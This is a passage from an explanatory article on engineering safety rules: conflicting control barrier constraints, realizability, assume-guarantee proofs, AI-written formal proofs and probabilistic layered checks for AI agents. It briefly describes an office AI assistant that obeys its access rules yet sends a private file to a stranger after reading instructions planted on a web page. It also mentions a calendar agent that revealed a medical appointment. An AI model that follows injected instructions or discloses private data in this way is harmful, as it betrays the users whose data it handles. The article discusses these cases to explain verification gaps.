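Engineers often enforce such constraints with control barrier functions. A barrier function h measures the safety margin in state x, so that h(x) ≥ 0 means the state is safe. Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, give the standard condition. For some number α > 0, every state must have a control u that satisfies

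dh/dt ≥ −α h(x)

where dh/dt, the rate at which the margin changes, depends on both x and u. The margin may shrink, but only in proportion to what is left of it. When it reaches zero it can't shrink any further, so a system that starts safe stays safe.

For the car ahead, let the margin be the gap minus the distance the cars would close in two seconds. The gap is 20 meters and closes at 8 m/s, so the margin is 20 − 16 = 4 meters. If the driver brakes at b m/s² and the other vehicles hold their speed, the margin changes at 2b − 8 m/s. With α = 0.5 per second, the condition is 2b − 8 ≥ −2, so the driver must brake at 3 m/s² or more.

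The same formula gives a margin of 8 meters to the truck, which isn't closing in yet. That margin changes at a rate of −2b, and the condition −2b ≥ −4 limits the car's braking to 2 m/s².

If the brakes can deliver up to 8 m/s², the rule for the car ahead allows braking at 3 to 8 m/s², and the rule for the truck allows 0 to 2 m/s². No braking rate satisfies both rules, even though both margins are still positive and no collision has occurred.

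When all constraints limit the same quantity, they can be met together exactly when the largest lower bound is no greater than the smallest upper bound, as Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. In the example, the lower bound is 3 and the upper bound is 2, so the constraints conflict. A car that can also steer has constraints on more than one quantity and needs a more general test. Cohen and colleagues state that constraints that are linear in the controls conflict exactly when multiplying them by some set of non-negative weights and adding them cancels the controls and leaves a false statement. In the example, adding b − 3 ≥ 0 to 2 − b ≥ 0 gives −1 ≥ 0, which is false.

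A single rule can also conflict with a machine's limits. In *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility of Optimal Control Problems Using Control Barrier Functions* (2020), a car with adaptive cruise control gets so close to the vehicle ahead that the distance rule requires more braking than the car's brakes can provide.

### Testing compatibility in advance

Increasing α removes some conflicts. With α = 1, the rule for the car ahead requires only 2 m/s² and the rule for the truck permits 4, so the car can obey both. But a larger α also lets the margins shrink faster, so increasing it may only postpone the conflict.

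Once the margins reach zero, α has no effect, because it multiplies them. Suppose the three vehicles travel at 12, 16 and 20 m/s with gaps of 8 meters. Both margins are then zero, and whatever α is, the middle car must both brake and accelerate at 2 m/s² or more. For linear systems, Mousavi and colleagues show how to tell in advance which conflicts tuning can remove and which require a redesign. Their method proves that the constraints are compatible throughout a region of states by solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem that can be solved quickly. In one of their examples, a machine limited to an acceleration of 2 could reach a permitted state where a constraint required 2.6. They changed other settings to exclude such states, then proved that any α of at least 7/19 in the final condition kept all five constraints compatible in all the remaining states.

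For systems described by polynomials, Pond and Hale (*Verification of High-Order Control Barrier Functions by Computing Class K Functions*, 2025) solve a series of optimization problems once, before the system runs. A solution guarantees that all the barrier conditions and the machine's limits remain compatible. They demonstrate this with seven constraints. If the method finds no solution, the constraints might still be compatible, because it searches only for controllers of a certain form. For systems that must both stay safe and settle at a target, *Verification and Synthesis of Compatible Control Lyapunov and Control Barrier Functions* (2024) derives exact conditions for compatibility that don't depend on a particular controller. Designers usually verify those two goals separately, so the combined controller can fail while it runs.

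A system's structure sometimes guarantees that its constraints are compatible. Cohen and colleagues prove this for systems with one control for each quantity that must stay within limits, provided the controls can steer those quantities independently. Their proof assumes that the controls can act with unlimited strength, so the guarantee may not hold for real brakes and motors, whose strength is limited.

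Without a proof in advance that the constraints can all be met, the controller can measure how close they are to conflicting. Yang and He (2026), in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, define a joint margin as the slack that the best available command leaves on the tightest constraint. For the car between 12 and 20 m/s traffic in the first example, the best command is to brake at 2.5 m/s², which misses both limits by 0.5 m/s², so the joint margin is −0.5 m/s². Every half second, Yang and He's controller considers nine commands, predicts the joint margin each would leave at the next step, and picks the command closest to the original plan among those that leave a large enough margin.

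In a simulated test, four drones had to reach a ship while staying within radio range of each other and of two fixed stations. In an easy version, the new controller and a standard one both completed all 20 runs. When the ship was about 11 percent farther out, the standard controller ended up with no permitted command in every run, while the new one completed all 20 by intervening one to two seconds earlier. At the moment of failure, the drone with the conflict was about 830 meters from its station, within the 850-meter limit, so the rules had become impossible to obey before any drone had broken one.

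The new controller looks only one step ahead, so these results don't prove that it always avoids a dead end. The filter in *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) has a similar gap. It can solve a small linear program to check whether the constraints for all nearby obstacles are compatible, but passing this check now doesn't guarantee passing it a moment later. When the constraints conflict, the drone uses a fallback command that the safety proof doesn't cover. Flying more slowly or taking obstacles into account sooner makes such conflicts less likely.

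### How long the check can take

Linear constraints at a single moment are easy to check, even in large numbers. Constraints that combine yes-or-no facts with "and", "or" and "not" can be much harder. Deciding whether they are consistent is NP-complete, which means a proposed solution can be verified quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Still, good software rarely has to try every combination.

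Until recently, many researchers accepted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the worst cases of 3-SAT, a version of the problem in which each constraint involves at most three facts, need exponential time. In *The Exponential Time Refutation*, Lance Fortnow (2026) reports that an AI system at OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, that a program called Lean checked the proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The hypothesis is therefore no longer a reason to think that such checks must take exponential time. The problem is still NP-complete, and the new methods are faster than exponential but not fast in the usual sense. Whether a fast method exists is the P versus NP question, which is still open.

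Realizability is harder to check because a program has to find a response to every possible sequence of inputs, not just one sequence that works. Engineers often write requirements like the arbiter's in linear temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "eventually". Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that checking realizability in this logic takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, which grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. For n = 10, that is a 309-digit number. Their result doesn't rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the refutation doesn't affect it. If the requirements involve unbounded integers or real numbers, as the microwave's do, no algorithm can answer every case.

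These are worst cases, and the checker that Gacek and colleagues built usually returned a result in under two seconds. Engineers can also save time by splitting the requirements into groups that don't affect each other, as the dressing robot's software does automatically. Testing these groups separately gives the same result as testing them together, because a response that works for one group can't interfere with a response that works for another.

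### Rules that everyone can obey may still allow harm

An empty list of rules is consistent and realizable, and deleting a rule never makes a realizable list fail. Engineers who care only about passing the check can therefore always pass it by deleting or weakening rules.

Rules that pass this check can also still allow harms that none of them covers. Suppose an office requires a manager's approval before its AI assistant may read private files, a log of every web page it opens, and a virus scan of every message it sends. The assistant can obey all three rules at once and still send a private file to a stranger who put instructions to do so on a web page.

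Gaps in the requirements can matter even when a computer writes the program directly from them. Kress-Gazit and Torfah describe an arbiter that must eventually answer every request from two processes and never serve both at once. One program that satisfies these rules ignores the requests and gives each process access in turn. If a grant of access starts a machine, the machine would then run when nobody had asked for it, which the designers presumably didn't want but hadn't ruled out.

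Finally, realizability only means that some implementation could obey the rules, and the one in use may not. The calendar agent that revealed a medical appointment could have moved the meeting and told everyone the new time without giving the reason. Even if its designers had written realizable rules requiring this, they would still have had to show that the agent followed them.

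## Proving the whole safe from its parts

The most direct way to show that a system follows its rules is to model all of it and have a program, called a model checker, visit every state the system can reach. This approach, called monolithic verification, works well for small systems, but each added component can multiply the number of states, a problem called state explosion. Engineers can avoid this with assume-guarantee reasoning, in which they check each component against a short description of its surroundings, then check that the surroundings fit the description.

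Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008), in *Learning to divide and conquer*, explain the method with a communication channel made of two components:

- **Input** accepts some data, sends it on, and waits for an acknowledgment. Its cycle is *input, send, ack*.
- **Output** receives the data, produces a result, and acknowledges it. Its cycle is *send, output, ack*.

The components perform *send* and *ack* together, because both have these actions, and each performs its remaining action alone. The safety property, called Order, requires inputs and outputs to alternate, starting with an input.

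Each component has three states, which makes nine pairs, but the channel can reach only four of them. It can only repeat *input, send, output, ack*, so Order holds. Twenty such channels side by side can reach 4²⁰ states, more than a trillion, but engineers can check each channel separately if the channels never affect each other. In most real systems the components affect each other, though often only through a few shared actions.

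### Writing down what a component relies on

Input doesn't satisfy Order by itself. If its surroundings acknowledged data without producing a result, it would accept a second input too early. It needs an assumption about its surroundings, which engineers write as a triple:

⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩

This means that whenever component M is part of a system that satisfies A, the system also satisfies P. The assumption A and the guarantee P form a contract. When a component needs no assumption, A is written as "true".

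The basic rule for two components has two premises:

1. ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩
2. ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩

If both premises hold, M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P. Because M₂ guarantees A whatever M₁ does, the combined system satisfies A. By premise 1, any system that contains M₁ and satisfies A also satisfies P.

For the channel, M₁ is Input, M₂ is Output, and P is Order. It is enough to assume that exactly one output occurs between each *send* and the next *ack*, and none at any other time. Under this assumption, Input can't accept new data before the previous result is out, so premise 1 holds. Output's cycle satisfies the assumption, so premise 2 also holds.

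The rule also applies to the overloaded circuit from the beginning. The inspector tested a 60-ampere machine with the other one off. The approval would still hold if the other machine drew up to 40 amperes, but it draws 60, so premise 2 fails. Premise 1 proves little without premise 2, since almost any machine is safe if we assume that nobody switches it on.

A model checker can test a triple by running M together with A and a copy of P that enters an added error state when P is violated. The triple is true exactly when the error state is unreachable. This saves work only if A is much simpler than M₂. M₂ itself would serve as the assumption whenever the whole system is safe, but premise 1 would then require checking the whole system at once.

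### When each component relies on the other

Sometimes each of two components behaves well only if the other does. If we prove each one's guarantee by assuming the other's, and then conclude that both guarantees hold, that conclusion can be false.

Suppose two displays instantly copy each other. Each one shows 0 if the other does, but both could be showing 7.

A delay and a known starting point make the argument valid. Suppose both displays start at 0, and each then shows what the other showed a second earlier. Whenever both show 0, they will both show 0 a second later, so they always show 0. Each guarantee depends only on what the other component did earlier, so the argument leads back to the start, when both guarantees hold without any assumption.

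This repair works for safety properties, because a violation happens at a definite moment, but not for requirements that something eventually happen. If two programs are each required to write once the other has written, both can wait forever without violating either requirement.

Păsăreanu and colleagues use a different repair. For two components, their circular rule has three premises:

1. ⟨A₁⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩
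2. ⟨A₂⟩ M₂ ⟨A₁⟩
3. ⟨true⟩ M₁ ⟨A₂⟩

The rule uses M₁ twice without circular reasoning. M₁ guarantees A₂ without any assumption, so M₂ guarantees A₁, and therefore M₁ guarantees P. The displays that instantly copy each other fail premise 3, because neither can guarantee a 0 on its own.

### Learning the assumption automatically

The assumption has to be strict enough to make M₁ safe and loose enough for M₂ to satisfy. Finding such an assumption by hand is difficult, which limited the method's use for years. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998) write in *You assume, we guarantee* that they had hoped to solve large verification problems quickly, but found that success depended critically on building suitable abstractions of the parts.

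Păsăreanu's team automated the search for the assumption with L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* builds a small state machine from a model checker's answers to two kinds of question. The first, called a query, is whether M₁ stays safe when its surroundings follow a particular sequence of actions. The second, called a conjecture, is whether both premises hold for a complete candidate assumption. If either premise fails, the model checker returns a counterexample.

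For the channel, the surroundings can affect Input or Order through three actions, *send*, *output* and *ack*. The search runs as follows:

1. L* starts with short queries. An *output* at the very beginning violates Order. A *send* or an *ack* doesn't, so the first candidate allows those two in any order and forbids outputs.
2. This candidate fails premise 1. It permits the run *input, send, ack, input*, which has two inputs and no output.
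3. L* now treats *send, ack* as unsafe. After more queries, it produces a candidate with two states, which requires an output between a single *send* and its *ack*.
4. Both premises hold, so the channel satisfies Order.

The two-state candidate forbids an output after two sends in a row. This does no harm here, but if engineers replace Output with a version that can accept several sends before it produces a result, Premise 2 fails on the sequence *send, send, output*.

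This failure could mean that the new system is unsafe or that the candidate is too strict. To find out which, the model checker runs Input with that sequence. Input never sends twice in a row, so Order still holds and the candidate was too strict. If Order had failed, the tool would have reported a real fault in the combined system. Two candidates later, L* reaches the weakest assumption, which allows every behavior of the surroundings that keeps Input safe, and both premises hold.

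The search always ends with either a proof or a real fault. Each candidate has more states than the one before, so if the weakest assumption has n states, L* proposes at most n − 1 wrong candidates. The number of queries grows at most in proportion to kn² + n log m, where k is the number of actions in the interface and m is the length of the longest counterexample. The number of queries therefore depends heavily on the size of the assumption.

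### Leaving actions out of the interface

One way to keep the assumption small is to ignore actions that don't affect the property. In another example from the same paper, two clients share a resource through a server. Each client can request the resource, receive a grant or a denial, and cancel its reservation when it finishes. The property is that the clients never use the resource at the same time.

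With all eight actions in the interface, L* learns an assumption with eight states. Requests and denials don't matter, because grants and cancellations are enough to determine who holds the resource. With only the four grant and cancellation actions, L* learns an assumption with three states.

A proof that uses a reduced interface is valid, but a reported violation might not be real. Suppose the interface also omits client 2's cancellation. The server grants the resource to client 2, client 2 cancels and gives it back, and the server grants it to client 1. With the cancellation hidden, both clients seem to hold the resource at the same time.

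The tool starts with the actions that the property mentions. When it finds a violation, it replays the sequence with the full interface. If the violation disappears, the tool compares the two runs, adds one or more of the actions that differ, and starts learning again.

### What splitting costs

Păsăreanu and colleagues compared this method with monolithic checks on several systems. In one, taken from the software of NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers, an arbiter gives competing users access to shared resources, and the rover must never drive and communicate at the same time. In another, the operator of a self-service gas station must give each customer the right change. The third, Chiron, is a graphical user interface in which a dispatcher notifies components called artists about events. Each run had a 30-minute limit on a computer with 1 gigabyte of memory.

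| System | Split proof | Monolithic check |
|---|---|---|
| Rover, 2 users | 1.6 s | 0.02 s |
| Rover, 4 users | 14 s | 1.5 s |
| Rover, 5 users | 35 s | 28 s |
| Rover, 6 users | 92 s | ran out of memory |
| Gas station, 5 customers | 47 s | 0.78 s |
| Chiron, 5 artists: notify before the next event arrives | 6.6 s | 1.2 s |
| Chiron, 5 artists: notify only after the event arrives | timed out | 1.5 s |

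The split proof was slower in every case that the monolithic check could finish. Its advantage on the rover is that its time grows more slowly. Going from four users to five multiplied the monolithic time by 19 and the split time by 2.6. The split time still grows quickly, so splitting delays state explosion without removing it. A computer with more memory could have checked the six-user rover whole, and splitting would then become the better choice only for a larger system.

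The team deliberately chose gas-station and Chiron properties that had caused trouble in an earlier study, which biased the comparison against splitting. They also gave splitting an advantage by working out a good order for the components beforehand, comparing all possible orders where they could.

The choice of split also matters. The Chiron run that timed out handled the components one after another. When the team instead put the two event dispatchers on one side and everything else on the other, the proof finished in 18 seconds and needed an assumption with only three states. The proof still took 12 times as long as the monolithic check.

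Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008), in *Breaking up is hard to do*, tested whether better splits would let split proofs handle larger systems than a monolithic check, which verifies the whole system at once. They tried every way of dividing each system into two parts, with two different verification tools, and made the systems larger by adding repeated tasks. The results, which they called discouraging, showed that the split proof could handle a larger system than the monolithic check in only a few cases, and then the system was only a few sizes larger.

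They tried every two-way split, so an unlucky choice can't explain this. A likelier explanation is that many systems have no split that leaves a simple assumption. The rover does have one. With the reduced interface, its largest assumption grew by just two states per user, from six to 14. With the full interface, the assumption had already reached 501 states with three users when the run timed out. Splitting works best when a system has many components, few actions cross the boundary, and the property depends on only some of those actions. When the assumption for M₁ must describe almost all of M₂'s behavior, it becomes nearly as complicated as M₂, and learning it is extra work.

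These timings also leave out a later saving. If engineers replace M₂, they only have to check that the new version still guarantees A. Premise 1 doesn't involve M₂, so its proof remains valid. A monolithic check has to start over after every change.

### Proofs that cover any number of servers

Visiting states one by one also can't prove a protocol safe for every number of participants, even with unlimited memory, because a check of six users doesn't cover seven. Engineers instead use an inductive invariant, a statement that is true at the start, stays true after every possible step, and rules out the bad outcome. "Both displays show 0" was the invariant for the delayed displays. For a large system, the invariant can be very complicated, because it has to stay true after every step that any part can take.

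*Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Dardik and Kang, 2025) finds a separate invariant for each component. Each invariant has to remain true only through its own component's steps, given that component's assumption about the rest of the system. Combining the invariants gives one for the whole system.

They first tried this on two-phase commit, a protocol that lets several databases agree on whether to carry out a transaction. A manager tells the databases to commit only after all of them have reported that they are ready, and otherwise tells them to abort. The property is that no database commits while another aborts. Dardik and Kang connected three components with contracts:

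- The **manager** assumes nothing. It guarantees that it sends a commit message only after every database has reported ready, and that it never sends commit to one and abort to another.
- The **network** assumes this about the messages sent. It guarantees the same about the messages that arrive.
- The **databases** assume this about the messages that arrive. They guarantee that they all reach the same outcome.

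An automatic tool called Endive found an invariant for the whole protocol in 34.8 seconds. Separate searches on its three parts took 6.1, 30.4 and 15.4 seconds. If these run in parallel, they finish in 30.4 seconds, slightly sooner than the search on the whole protocol, but they use more computing time in total, about 52 seconds. Most of that time goes to the network, the largest part.

The method helped more with a protocol that MongoDB uses to keep copies of a database consistent. Endive failed to find an invariant for the whole protocol, so Dardik and Kang wrote one by hand, and its proof took 1,686 steps. When they split the protocol into three components, Endive found an invariant for the smallest, and they wrote the other two by hand. The three proofs took 61, 123 and 188 steps, 372 in all. In both studies, they also chose the splits and wrote the contracts themselves, and the running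 times don't include that work.

The contracts also show which parts of the protocol depend on which facts. The part that runs elections guarantees that each term of office has at most one leader, and the part that keeps the log of requests assumes it. An engineer who wants to change the election method can see that the new one must preserve this guarantee.

### When nobody can prove the other half

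The basic rule requires proving premise 2, which may be impossible with a large neural network. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies an experimental system that steers an airplane along a taxiway. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the plane's distance from the center line and its angle to the line, and a controller steers accordingly. The plane must stay within 8 meters of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

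The team modeled the controller and the plane's movement as M₁ and left out the camera and the network. They first confirmed that M₁ is safe when every estimate is correct. Then they computed the weakest assumption, which describes every sequence of estimates that keeps the plane safe. With nine possible estimates, M₁ had 99 states and the assumption had seven. With 303 possible estimates, M₁ had 92,709 states and the assumption, which took 82 seconds to compute, had 301. The assumption stayed small because the network, however many parameters it has, affects the plane only through its estimates.

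The network doesn't have to be accurate to be safe. If the plane is to the right of the line and pointing right, three of the nine estimates are acceptable, since all three make the controller turn left. The network's developers can use such conditions as requirements for testing and training.

Proving premise 2 would require a model of every image the camera might take, in any light. The team instead built a monitor that checks the network's estimates against the assumption as they arrive. The monitor can't access the plane's true position, so it has to be stricter than the full assumption. The team used error rates on 11,108 images to calculate how likely the network is to violate the assumption. The probability approached 1 as the trip grew longer, even for the more accurate of two networks, so the plane needs a safe response to a violation. Developers can place similar monitors on an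 AI agent's tool calls, or write contracts that need to hold only with a stated probability.

### Proofs written by AI

For ordinary software, the main obstacle used to be the labor of writing proofs. The correctness proofs for the C compiler CompCert have eight times as many lines as the compiler itself, according to *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), a post on the website of Dafny, a programming language built for verification.

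In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to change this because proofs suit language models unusually well. If a model writes nonsense, a proof checker rejects it and the model tries again. The checker is a small program that people have verified separately, so it is very hard to get a false proof past it.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Anthropic, working with a company called Theorem, had used its AI model Claude to prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to require years of expert effort, but this project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

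The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic turned the expected result of each test into the statement that the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Testing could never establish this, because there are 256¹⁰⁰ possible inputs of exactly 100 bytes alone, a number with 241 digits. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq verified them. Claude also found and patched bugs, some of them unnoticed for years.

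Proofs that take less effort to produce could make assume-guarantee reasoning more practical, because much of the work is finding assumptions and invariants. Dardik and Kang had to write two invariants by hand where Endive failed. A language model could now attempt this, with a checker to catch its mistakes. The proofs for the 123 libraries don't show how well it would do, because each covers a single-threaded program, with no concurrent components whose states multiply.

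Someone still has to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. They describe how the head of Anthropic's coding tool had an AI model formalize the company's software kit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but note that finding them this way doesn't establish that the remaining code is correct. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in arguing that expert help is needed, but a proof does establish only what its specification states, under its model and assumptions.

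### What a proof leaves out

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification but notes that formally verified systems can still have bugs. Bugs can remain in several ways even when the proof is valid.

The model may differ from the real system. Dardik and Kang's proof covers a written specification of MongoDB's protocol, and a programmer could make a mistake when implementing it. The specification also assumes that a failed server goes silent and never sends corrupted messages. Anthropic avoided the gap between specification and code by proving properties of the compiled programs, but those proofs still depend on a model of the processor and of Linux.

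The property may also be too narrow. A library that never crashes can still return a wrong answer or reveal a password. The taxiing plane could satisfy both of its safety properties and still hit another plane on the center line. Splitting the proof into parts doesn't fix this, because the combined proof establishes only the property the engineers started with.

Finally, an assumption may be false when the system is in use. This is the most likely way for a set of separately proved components to fail together. As a triple, each library's proof reads roughly as follows:

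⟨input under 64 MB, one thread, Linux behaves as modeled⟩ test program ⟨no crash⟩

Suppose a developer combines two proved libraries, one that unpacks compressed files and one that reads the contents. A user submits a 1-megabyte file, which the first library unpacks to 200 megabytes and passes to the second. The second library may now crash. Both proofs are correct, but neither covers an input of that size. To use the second proof, the developer has to establish premise 2, either by proving a limit on the first library's output or by adding a check that rejects anything too large. The developer also has to make sure the application calls each library the way its test program does, because the proofs cover only those entry points.

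## Adding up small risks and dividing shared limits

A proof can rule out a failure, but most approvals only establish that a failure is unlikely. An inspector may accept a part that fails once in 10,000 uses, and a company may let an AI agent act if its serious mistakes are about that rare. Anyone who approves many such decisions needs to know their combined risk, which depends on how often the failures happen together.

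### A thousand small risks

Suppose a company makes 1,000 decisions, each of which fails with probability 0.0001. By the union bound, the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate chances:

P(at least one failure) ≤ p₁ + ... + pₙ

Here the sum is 10 percent. The true figure can be lower, because the sum counts an occasion with several failures several times.

| How the failures are related | Chance of at least one |
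|---|---|
| No two ever happen together | 10% |
| They are independent | 9.5% |
| They always happen together | 0.01% |

The last row could describe 1,000 decisions that all rely on one server and fail only when it does. Every row has the same individual probabilities, so they aren't enough to determine which row applies.

They do limit the answer to a range, whose ends are called the Fréchet bounds. If decision i succeeds with probability sᵢ, then

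max(0, s₁ + ... + sₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ min(s₁, ..., sₙ)

These are the best possible bounds for anyone who knows only the separate probabilities, as Salako (2025) notes in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*. To get an exact answer, one can use the chain rule:

P(all succeed) = P(1 succeeds) × P(2 succeeds, given that 1 did) × P(3 succeeds, given that 1 and 2 did) × ...

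The chain rule holds for every kind of dependence, but somebody has to measure how often each decision succeeds when the earlier ones have.

Engineers who can't measure how failures depend on each other can use the union bound, which never understates the risk. Assuming independence can understate it badly, especially in systems with backups. If two smoke alarms each fail 1 percent of the time, the chance that both fail is 0.01 percent if their failures are independent, but it could be as high as 1 percent if they share a battery.

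The union bound also needs probabilities from the combined system. For example, the office assistant could leak a file only with all three of its permissions. Tests of each permission alone would put the risk of a leak at zero, so the sum would also be zero. The bound covers failures that accumulate but can't reveal one that appears only in the combination.

### Three layers of checks for an AI agent

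Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, apply these rules to agents built on language models. They use probabilistic contracts, in which a component's guarantee holds with a stated probability when its assumption holds. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms, check on the residents, bring water if they need it, and leave anyone who is resting alone. The robot's plan passes through three layers:

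- The **user layer** checks the plan before the robot observes anything. It rejects a plan that enters unauthorized rooms or takes a running camera through a bathroom.
- The **operational layer** uses sensor data to check whether the robot's certification covers the current situation. It blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way.
- The **functional layer** checks the robot's movements as they happen, and stops it if a resident steps into its path.

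Each layer relies on the guarantee of the one before it. If each of three layers holds 99 percent of the time, the Fréchet bounds put the safety of the whole between 97 and 99 percent. If the layers failed independently, it would be 97.03 percent, so knowing how their failures are related makes little difference here. It matters more when layers are less reliable. For layers at 95, 90 and 92 percent, the paper's illustrative figures, the range is 77 to 90 percent.

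The chain rule can give a higher probability of safety than assuming independence if the user layer removes plans that would have caused trouble later. In the paper's hypothetical example, this raises the success rates of the later layers to 94 and 96 percent, making the whole system safe 85.7 percent of the time, compared with 78.7 percent under independence.

Another of the paper's formulas gives a ceiling but is presented as a floor, an error that could matter. The formula starts from the 77 percent floor and adds the chance that each pair of layers fails together (2 percent for each of three pairs), which gives 83 percent. This is too high to be a floor because the formula omits a correction for cases where all three layers fail. The paper's exact formula includes the correction and gives 82.6 percent. Adding only two of the three pairs gives a valid floor of 81 percent.

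The 85.7 and 82.6 percent figures also contradict each other, because both come from exact formulas for the same probability. If the user and operational layers fail together 2 percent of the time, the operational layer's success rate after the user layer succeeds is 91.6 percent, not 94.

### Can a single layer be enough?

Bensalem and colleagues claim that a single layer can never be enough, and they argue from timing. Before the robot has sensor data about a room, it can't tell whether a procedure is under way there. A check at that moment gives the same answer either way, so it either lets the robot into a room it should avoid or keeps it out of a room it should enter. Checking a movement before it happens also requires predicting it. This part of the argument is sound, and it shows that no check made before the robot starts can be exact.

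The paper's argument doesn't show that an agent needs three layers, because one program could check the plan, read the sensors, and keep checking while the robot moves. The paper counts such a program as three layers with hidden boundaries, which makes its claim true by definition. Separate layers are easier to audit, which is a good reason to build them but doesn't show that they are necessary. The paper also requires the plan check to finish before any observation. A robot that can read its sensors without moving could check its plan and its surroundings together before its first action, and would then need only two stages.

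Under the paper's floor formula, a two-point gain in one layer exactly offsets a two-point loss in another. This contradicts the paper's claim that strengthening one layer can't make up for a gap in another, although the whole can never be safer than its weakest layer.

The paper discusses four alternative views:

- **Training.** Developers could train the model itself to be safe. The paper welcomes this as a complement but doubts that it can replace contracts, because certification needs guarantees that people can check and combine.
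- **Certainty.** A yes-or-no guarantee is better than a probability where one is available. The paper argues that a whole system can't have one, because both the model's output and the robot's surroundings vary by chance.
- **Speed.** Three checks in a row may be too slow for fast control, so the paper limits its proposal to agents that have time to plan.
- **Usefulness.** A layer that blocks every action would pass certification. The paper has no theoretical answer to this, and cites one system that prevented nearly all attacks while still completing most of its tasks.

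The probabilities are also hard to measure. Each step an agent takes depends on the earlier ones, so statistical methods that assume independent samples don't apply. If the layers share a language model, they can fail together, and developers have to measure the probabilities again when they replace that model.

### Giving each step a share of the risk

Engineers can also use the union bound in reverse to divide up a total risk, as in chance-constrained planning. There, wind or sensor errors may push a vehicle off course, and the plan has to keep the total probability of breaking a constraint below a limit. Computing that joint probability is usually too hard, as Barbosa and Löfberg (2026) explain in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*. Engineers instead give each constraint at each step its own share of the risk. If the shares add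 up to no more than the limit, the total risk can't exceed it.

Equal shares are the simplest choice but often too cautious. Suppose a vehicle takes 100 steps past a wall with a total risk limit of 1 percent, and its position at each step has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 centimeters. With equal shares of 0.01 percent, the vehicle must aim at least 37 centimeters from the wall at every step. If space is limited at only one step, engineers can give that step 0.9 percent and divide the other 0.1 percent among the remaining 99. The vehicle then needs 24 centimeters at that step and 43 centimeters at the others, where it has plenty of room.

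Pilipovsky and Tsiotras (2020), in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation*, tested uneven shares of risk on a simulated spacecraft that docks with another in 15 steps. The total risk of leaving the other craft's line of sight could be at most 3 percent. Their program first plans with equal shares and calculates the plan's actual risk at each boundary and step. It then moves unused risk to the places where the plan has reached its limit, and plans again until the shares stop changing.

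The plan's true risk was 1.23 percent with equal shares, less than half the limit, and 2.998 percent with uneven shares. The plan with uneven shares permitted a wider spread of final positions and speeds, but it improved overall performance only slightly.

Some shares can be zero. A vehicle avoids a rectangular obstacle if it stays beyond any one of its four sides, so the other three sides don't need a share. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) uses this fact to improve on equal shares without extra optimization.

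Finding the best shares can take a lot of computing time. Barbosa and Löfberg chose the shares and one of 125 control laws together for a simulated vehicle. With one obstacle, their three methods averaged 0.35, 4.9 and 9.2 seconds per decision, while trying every control law in turn took 224 seconds.

Even when the limit is divided in the best way, the union bound can overstate the total risk. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) finds that this matters little when the limit is small. If failures are independent and the limit is 1 percent, the true risk is only about 0.005 percentage points lower than the limit. But a vehicle that is too close to a wall at one step will probably be too close at the next, and when failures coincide like this, the bound can greatly overstate the risk.

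### What fixed shares of a limit cost

The same problem arises when users share a limited amount of money, disk space or electric current. When two machines shared a circuit, the best pair of fixed caps ruled out half of the safe combinations. The fraction ruled out grows quickly with more users.

Suppose n users draw amounts x₁, ..., xₙ, none of them negative, and the total may not exceed L. The share of safe combinations that fixed caps can allow follows in three steps:

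1. **The safe region has volume Lⁿ/n!.** Replace the amounts with their running totals x₁, x₁ + x₂, and so on. This doesn't change the volume, and it turns each safe combination into a list of n numbers between 0 and L in increasing order. All such lists, in any order, have volume Lⁿ, and only one of the n! possible orders is increasing.
2. **The best caps allow a volume of (L/n)ⁿ.** All users may reach their caps at once, so the caps must add up to at most L. The volume they allow is the product of the caps, which is largest when each cap is L/n.
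3. **The ratio is n!/nⁿ.** This is the second volume divided by the first.

| Users | Share of safe combinations allowed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 5 | 3.8% |
| 10 | 0.036% |

In large groups, each additional user divides the share of safe combinations that equal caps allow by about 2.7. This figure counts every safe combination equally, which may not match how people use the resource. If every user always draws about the same amount, equal caps block no safe use. They block the most when a few users at a time need a lot and the rest need little.

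### Keeping a running total

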